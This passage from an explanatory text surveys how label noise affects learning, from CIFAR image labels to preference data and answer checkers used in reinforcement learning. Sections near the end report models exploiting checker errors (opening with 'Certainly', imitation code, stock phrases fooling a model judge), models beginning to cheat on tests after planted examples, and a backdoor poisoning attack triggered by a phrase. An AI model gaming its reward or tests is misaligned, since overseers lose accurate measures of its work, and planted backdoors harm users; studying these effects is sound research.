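On CIFAR-10, human errors at a rate of 9% lower accuracy by 5 points, almost as much as synthetic errors at 40%. The synthetic errors copy how often people confuse each pair of classes instead of flipping labels uniformly, so the comparison measures only the harm from which pictures within a class are mislabeled. The 40% set of human labels is somewhat artificial because no single worker produced it, but the gap between human and synthetic errors is already 4 to 6 points in the other sets. On CIFAR-100 the gap almost disappears, perhaps because a list of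 confusions among 100 classes already captures most of what makes a picture misleading.

The gap probably arises because a random flip usually lands on a clear picture, where many similar pictures with correct labels outweigh it. Human errors collect on pictures that resemble another class and tend to share the same wrong label, so they shift the boundary between the classes. But for halfspaces with a rare positive class, Mazumdar and his co-authors found errors near the boundary easier than random flips.

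The training method matters too. DivideMix, which uses two networks to pick out labels that are probably wrong, scored 92.6% on the set with 40% human errors and only 0.3 points higher with synthetic errors. Another method, ELR, did slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones on CIFAR-10.

### Surviving random labels and memorising them

Two results from 2017 seem to conflict. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled handwritten digit, and their network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Their networks fitted all of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

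The labels still carried information about the digits, because out of every 101 labels, about 11 give the right digit and about 10 give each of the others. With ten classes, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of labels are wrong, and only then do random errors destroy all the information. Rolnick and his co-authors also found that the amount of data needed grew with the dilution, as it does under RCN. Completely random labels contain no pattern, so a model can fit them only by memorising each one.

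Zhang's result undermines the usual argument for minimising disagreements, because a network that can fit any labels can reach zero disagreements, while the target still contradicts a fraction η of the labels. In practice, the order in which networks learn seems to protect them. Wei and colleagues cite several experiments with synthetic noise in which networks fitted the correctly labelled examples first and memorised the wrong labels only later, so stopping training early can help.

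Human errors weaken this protection. Wei and colleagues found that their networks memorised wrong human labels more readily than wrong synthetic ones at the same error rate. They suggest this is because workers mislabel pictures when the wrong label fits part of what the picture shows.

Recent experiments with language models show a similar split between learning and memorising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answers to a growing share of training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Alibaba's Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were wrong. Meta's Llama models tended to score well in training but poorly on new problems. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a model's tolerance of bad training signals depends on how well it already suits the task.

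### Preference labels

Developers train chat models partly on preference labels, in which a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. An error reverses the pair, so RCN is an obvious model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on such pairs. The corrected loss has the same form as the correction by Natarajan and colleagues, including the division by 1 − 2η. The guide puts most real noise rates between 5% and 20%.

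There is little evidence about what real label errors look like. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to check two public collections of human preferences. The model disagreed with 25% of the labels in a set of conversations and 20% in a set of summaries, and reversing all of those labels before DPO gave better results than leaving them unchanged. If the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, as the paper concludes, then more than a tenth of the labels in each set were wrong. This does not show whether the errors were random, because even under RCN a good model would mostly disagree with flipped labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes, without measuring it, that the chance of a flip depends on the content of the two answers. This is plausible, since two nearly equal answers are easy to confuse.

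*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used a less common kind of label that records which of two preferences is stronger, and randomly flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of these labels. Both correlation measures used to judge the trained models fell as the noise rose. The accuracy of one variant rose slightly, which the paper attributes to reduced overfitting.

Planted errors can be more efficient. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites an attack that steers a model towards a chosen behaviour by flipping a small, selected subset of pairs, and a proof that an attacker who can only add new pairs may need a large number of them. This contrast resembles the one between nasty and malicious noise. None of these studies compares random and chosen flips at the same rate, so they do not show how much worse the chosen ones are.

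### Random errors in answer checkers

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often replace the human judge. It compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker's verdict is the label, and it can be wrong because the checker accepted a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejected a right one (a false negative).

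Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors of both kinds. Their result depends on one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

J is the factor 1 − η₊ − η₋ from class-conditional noise, which equals 1 − 2η when both rates are η. In the idealised model, training improves accuracy when J is positive, has no systematic effect when J is zero, and makes the model worse when J is negative. When J is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning, and the final accuracy is the same as with a perfect checker.

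Real training runs end before the slower learner catches up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, the model scored 20.8 with a clean checker. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. So the direction of random errors made some difference even when J was the same.

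The best-known result on tolerance comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while clean rewards brought it to 75.9%. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

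The Qwen figures should be read with caution because some of the apparent tolerance of noise may come from knowledge the model had before training began. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 55% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 4%. In another study they review, completely random rewards raised that Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21 points, though the gains largely vanished on a newer competition.

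Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, kept the error rate constant and varied how the errors were grouped. For each of 374 short programming problems, a model wrote several programs, each checked with three tests. The researchers flipped 10% of the verdicts in four ways. The table shows the final scores, out of 1, on other problems for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, which come from different Chinese developers.

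| What each coin toss could flip | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every verdict on a problem | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's verdicts on all programs for a problem | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All verdicts on one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single verdict | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Surprisingly, errors that affected a whole problem at once did less harm than more independent ones. The training method compares each program with the others for the same problem. Reversing every verdict for a problem exactly reverses these comparisons, so if this happens with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one. Scattered flips also change the spread of scores among a problem's programs. The method divides by this spread, so the formula no longer holds. Many of the noisy scores come from only one or two training runs, so the differences are uncertain.

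When whole problems were reversed, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean score at rates up to 20% and lost about 2 points at 30%. At 40% and above, it did much worse. The confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general safe threshold. They also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, whereas a checker with a permanent blind spot would repeat the same errors.

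### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer produces the same errors every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a data set that earlier researchers had used to show that models learn well from 100% wrong answers. They found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker had sometimes marked an equivalent form of the right answer as wrong.

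With those removed, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The loss averaged 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 at 100%. At 50%, a method that corrects for known error rates did not consistently help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rate. Such methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether an answer is right, but these errors depended on the question.

Zhu and Kang also compared two kinds of wrong answer, each at a rate of 100%. Training on the model's own mistakes worked about as well as rewarding correct formatting alone, or slightly worse. Random numbers made the model worse than it was before training. This is consistent with the results for random flips, because the checker still accepts most right answers at a flip rate of 20% but rejects nearly all of them when the reference answer is a random number.

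Their last experiment used real human errors. In a random sample of 600 database questions from a widely used training set, they found mistakes in 372 of the reference queries. Models trained on the original sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one. They did not test random errors at the same 62% rate, so the experiment shows how much the real errors reduced accuracy but not whether their pattern made the loss larger.

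### When the model can find the errors

In the classical theory, the distribution D of instances is fixed. In RLVR, the model writes the answers that the checker judges, so training can shift the distribution towards answers the checker wrongly accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, where they could track the correct verdict throughout. The table gives the share of test questions answered correctly after training. OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

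| Checker's error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
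| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Consistent rejections did little harm, because the models learned to avoid the formatting mark. Consistent acceptances did much more harm. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and mostly kept their arithmetic, but every such answer earned full reward, so the reward did little to encourage better arithmetic. With "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number.

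These comparisons do not hold the error rate constant, and could not easily do so, because the models learned to produce the near misses that the checker accepted. Within about 50 training steps, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100%. Egashira and colleagues ran one test that separates the pattern of errors from their initial rate. They halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. The new errors were a strict subset of the old ones, yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

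Whether a model exploits an error depends on how often it already produces the trigger for the false reward and on whether answers with that trigger tend to be right. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so the error did not harm it. When the word earned a false reward only half the time, the other models stopped exploiting it.

Real checkers can make errors that don't behave like uniform random flips. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, stock opening phrases could fool the language model that served as the checker. After training, 94% of the outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". Another study found that a checker without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

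Some systematic errors do not grow, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with real programming tests that let some faulty programs through. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not increase during training, and performance on separate problems hardly suffered. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that an audit could have identified beforehand. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, though 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

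A small share of planted examples of cheating can be enough to make a model start cheating. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which 1.2% of the example solutions given to six models involved cheating on the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Under RCN, the harm depends on the share of wrong labels, whereas in some poisoning attacks it depends on the number of poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared,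 although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

More data helps a learner under random flips, but the extra clean text did not help here because none of it contained the trigger phrase. In the customs example with two indistinguishable targets, the adversary had to supply as many false reports of accompanied travellers as there were honest ones, but an attacker who invents a kind of traveller nobody has seen has no honest reports to match.

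The attack does not contradict the limits for malicious noise, which apply to error on instances drawn from D. Inputs containing the trigger phrase have almost zero probability under D, so a model can satisfy the PAC criterion and still fail every time someone types the phrase.
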